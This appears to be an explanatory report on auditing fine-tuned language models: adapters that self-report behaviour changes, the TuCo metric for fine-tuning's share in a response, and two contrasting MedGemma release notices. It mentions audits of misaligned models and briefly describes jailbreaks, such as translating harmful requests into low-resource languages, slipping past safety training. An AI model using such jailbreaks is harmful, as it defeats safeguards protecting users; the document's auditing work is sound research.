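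On new models but familiar categories, this adapter was right 72.6% of the time for Qwen and 60.6% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training set would have been right 64.6% and 53.7% of the time. When the categories were also new, the adapter was right 56.3% and 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for the constant answer. These gains are small, and for Gemma on new categories the gain is only 0.9 percentage points.

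The adapters also generated longer reports, which another model scored against reference reports. A language model had generated the references by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' actual responses. For a single release, developers could make that comparison themselves and give users the result. Self-reports are more useful for screening many fine-tuned models, where full testing would be expensive.

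### Why a fluent description is not a cause

A well-written description can be wrong without any sign of the error in its wording. In one of the news tests, a coalition had campaigned to remove armed officers from schools, but the model reported that the coalition had campaigned to remove school uniforms.

Even an accurate description doesn't identify a cause, because the loss rewards only the right words. If one update changes a model's attention matrices and another changes its MLPs, and both make the model talk about basketball, "basketball" is the correct answer for both. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations they produce. Automatic labels for individual subcomponents are no more reliable, as the mislabelled German subcomponent showed.

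The adapter's training also affects its reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless behaviours to the adapter's training set, the average rate of correct reports on the same group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

To see where the reports come from, Yoshida and colleagues paired models that had become safer with models that had become riskier, and copied activations between them just before the word "safer" or "riskier". Outputs of the original weights in late MLP layers had the largest effect on the answer. Those weights are identical in both models, so their outputs could differ only because the updates had changed the activations reaching them. The experiment helps explain how a model forms its report, but it doesn't show which part of the update made the model comply with more harmful requests.

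Evaluators can check a description by treating it as a prediction. If the adapter's output is that a model now mentions the NBA, they can give both checkpoints the same new prompts and count the references. The person counting should not know which checkpoint produced which answer. It also helps to run the adapter on the earlier model and on fine-tuned models without the behaviour, to measure how often it gives the NBA description when that description is false.

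More references in the later model's responses would support the claim that its behaviour changed. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the change may appear only with a trigger that none of the prompts contains. In that case, the notice should present the description as an unconfirmed warning.

Finding the cause still requires sufficiency and rollback tests, and these should measure the behaviour itself rather than the model's description of it. Removing a component might stop the model from describing its interest in basketball without stopping it from bringing up basketball.

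### How much did fine-tuning affect this response?

A user may instead want to know whether an update affected one answer. *TuCo* proposes a metric for this called the tuning contribution, which measures how much of a model's internal activity on one prompt comes from fine-tuning. Computing it requires access to both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model.

Let $x_\ell$ be the fine-tuned model's activations on entering layer $\ell$. The method runs both models' versions of the layer on these same activations and splits the result:

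$$P_\ell = f_\ell^{\text{pre}}(x_\ell), \qquad F_\ell = f_\ell^{\text{fine}}(x_\ell) - f_\ell^{\text{pre}}(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + P_\ell + F_\ell.$$

$P_\ell$ is what the pre-trained layer would have added to the residual stream, and $F_\ell$ is the difference that fine-tuning made. The method then adds up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compares their sizes:

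$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\big\|_1 + \big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|_1}.$$

The size $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the pre-training parts sum to (6, −2) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, 1), the sizes are 8 and 2, so TuCo is 2/(8 + 2), or 0.2.

This method splits activations rather than weights. For a single matrix, the fine-tuning part would be $\Delta W x$, which one could divide among the components of the update. But a layer contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so its fine-tuning part, $F_\ell$, cannot be divided as simply. The fine-tuning parts of different layers can also cancel out. If one layer adds (3, 0) and a later one adds (−3, 0), their sum is zero, even though the layers in between received altered activations.

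The researchers tested whether the fine-tuning part matters for behaviour by multiplying every $F_\ell$ by the same factor. Making the fine-tuning part 25% larger increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The researchers infer that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs, but the experiment shows only that the fine-tuning part makes the model agree with them more. On MMLU, choosing the best factor for each subject improved average accuracy by 1.0% to 2.7%, depending on the model.

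TuCo was usually higher for chats than for web text, as expected, since chats resemble the fine-tuning data. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89% of the time, but in the ninth only 63% of the time.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three kinds generally lowered TuCo, including translating harmful requests into languages with little text online. In Llama 2 13B, English requests had the highest TuCo and Malayalam ones the lowest. But in Gemma 7B, requests in Japanese usually had lower TuCo than those in Swahili and Malayalam, although Japanese is far more common online.

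TuCo was also lower in most of the models when jailbreaks succeeded. This is useful to researchers studying where safety training has little influence. A user would learn much less from a value of 0.2, because it doesn't show which behaviour changed or whether it improved. The earlier model's answer to the same prompt would be more helpful.

### Two notices for one medical model

Suppose that a company plans to replace Gemma with MedGemma in its app and has only the results of the medical audit to go on. It could write this notice:

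> We plan to replace Gemma-3-4B-IT with MedGemma-4B-IT. In tests, the new model answered 58.2% of 1,810 medical multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for the old one. Some of these questions may have been in its training data, and the tests did not involve patients or clinicians. On 7,325 questions about other subjects, the two models scored about the same overall, but the new one scored at least two percentage points lower on the eight question sets listed below. Nobody has yet confirmed those drops on new questions. If you use the app for any of these subjects, we recommend comparing both models on your own questions before you switch. Neither model should be used to make decisions about treatment.

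The same results could also lead to this one:

> MedGemma-4B-IT gives more reliable medical advice than Gemma-3-4B-IT. Its training stored new medical knowledge in the MLP layers and left its general abilities unchanged. We will release a patch to remove any remaining side effects, which come from the same layers.

The audit supports none of the claims in the second notice, although it is shorter and sounds more expert. A model that chooses the right option in an exam question may still give a patient unreliable advice, and *Beyond Endpoint Gains* states that its results are not clinical validation. Scores dropped on eight question sets, which is a reason to doubt that general abilities were unchanged. The matched controls weaken the claim about the MLP layers, and a patch that removed the MLP changes would also remove most of the medical gain.

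The first notice doesn't mention components. A technical appendix could describe the component tests, including the good results from adding only half of the update. But those results would not justify offering users the half-strength model as a better version, because *Beyond Endpoint Gains* uses such mixtures only to study the update and does not recommend deploying them.
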